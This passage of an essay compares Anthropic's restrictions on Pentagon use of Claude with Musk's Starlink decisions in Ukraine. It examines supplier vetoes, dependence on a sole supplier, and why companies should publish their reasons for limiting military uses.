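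OpenAI's filters are closer to a veto, because they can block a request in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon knows about them in advance but does not know exactly which requests they will stop. A developer that enforces its limits with technical filters has a duty to the customer to test them thoroughly, with realistic requests, before anyone's life depends on the answer.

Leamer's mechanic analogy fits the cases he has in mind, in which a supplier approves each mission, but it fits Anthropic's weapons restriction badly. A mechanic who says that a jet is unsafe to fly in ice is not asking to see the flight path, and an air force would want the warning. This safety argument does not justify the surveillance restriction, because Anthropic's main objection there was that Claude would work too well.

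### Sole suppliers and replaceable ones

Ukraine could not go to another company. In 2025 Starlink had more than 7,900 satellites in orbit, while its nearest rival, the European service OneWeb, had about 650. Reuters quoted an industry analyst who said that no existing system could replace it. Musk wrote that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse if I turned it off".

The Pentagon is in a similar position with Starshield. Clayton Swope of CSIS told Jeans that SpaceX has the government "over the barrel", partly because it earns most of its money elsewhere. The price dispute during the Iran war shows that a sole supplier can restrict an army without raising an ethical objection. If SpaceX did almost double the cost of an American drone in wartime, it affected how many the Pentagon could afford. Yet the critics who accuse Anthropic of usurping elected leaders have said much less about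 prices.

Claude's position resembled Starlink's more in February 2026 than it does now, because the Pentagon had no other model on its most sensitive systems and, as Abiri notes, had integrated Claude too deeply to remove it at once. The democratic objection to Anthropic's terms was therefore strongest before the Pentagon finished replacing Claude in October.

The same facts weaken the institute's argument that hundreds of companies are competing for the work Anthropic turned down. If so, Anthropic had no veto, because the Pentagon could hire one of them instead. The institute's stronger point is that removing embedded software takes time, during which the supplier has leverage. A supplier with that leverage should give long notice of any new restriction, keep the existing service running and help with the change. Amodei offered to help with a transition. Musk, by contrast, told Ukraine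 in October 2022 that SpaceX could not pay for Starlink there indefinitely, then reversed himself in a post the next day.

Buyers can also reduce their dependence on a single supplier. Poland's foreign minister, Radoslaw Sikorski, said that in peacetime a government wants the best product at the best price, but in wartime it wants duplicated systems. The Pentagon now has this duplication for AI models. It is also looking for competitors to Starlink, though finding one may take years.

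### Reasons that other people can examine

Musk did not publicly explain the Crimea refusal until a biography reported it, and he has never explained the reported order near Kherson. Several motives were possible. He feared nuclear war, Russia had warned the United Nations that commercial satellites could become targets, and he had been complaining about the cost of the service. A private citizen whose satellites an enemy might shoot down has a legitimate interest in how an army uses them. But because he did not give his reasons at the time, Ukraine could not respond to them or rule out that pressure from Moscow or a business interest had decided the matter.

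Anthropic published its reasons during the dispute, so the Pentagon, rival developers and independent researchers could criticize those reasons. Critics could point out the tension between Amodei's technical and political arguments, which is embarrassing for the company but useful to everyone else.

Anthropic was less open about the model itself. Abiri quotes its admission that models for the American military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution" as the public version of Claude, so outsiders can only guess at the principles for the version that soldiers use. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless relied partly on the published constitution when it upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company.

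Google's record is mixed too. It published its weapons pledge, but the public learned from Bloomberg about the ethics review behind its withdrawal from the drone competition. If a company will not say which weapons work it turned down, or why, its employees and customers have to guess what its rules are.

Abiri warns that openness is not the same as legitimacy, because publishing a document does not make its authors accountable to the people it affects. I agree that a public explanation would not have given Musk the authority to decide the fate of the Russian fleet. But openness lets accountable people respond. Congress can write a different rule if it dislikes Anthropic's published one, and in October senators got Ukraine's connections restored ten days after they learned about the cap. In 2022 nobody in Congress could object to a boundary in the Black Sea that SpaceX had not disclosed even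 to the army relying on it.
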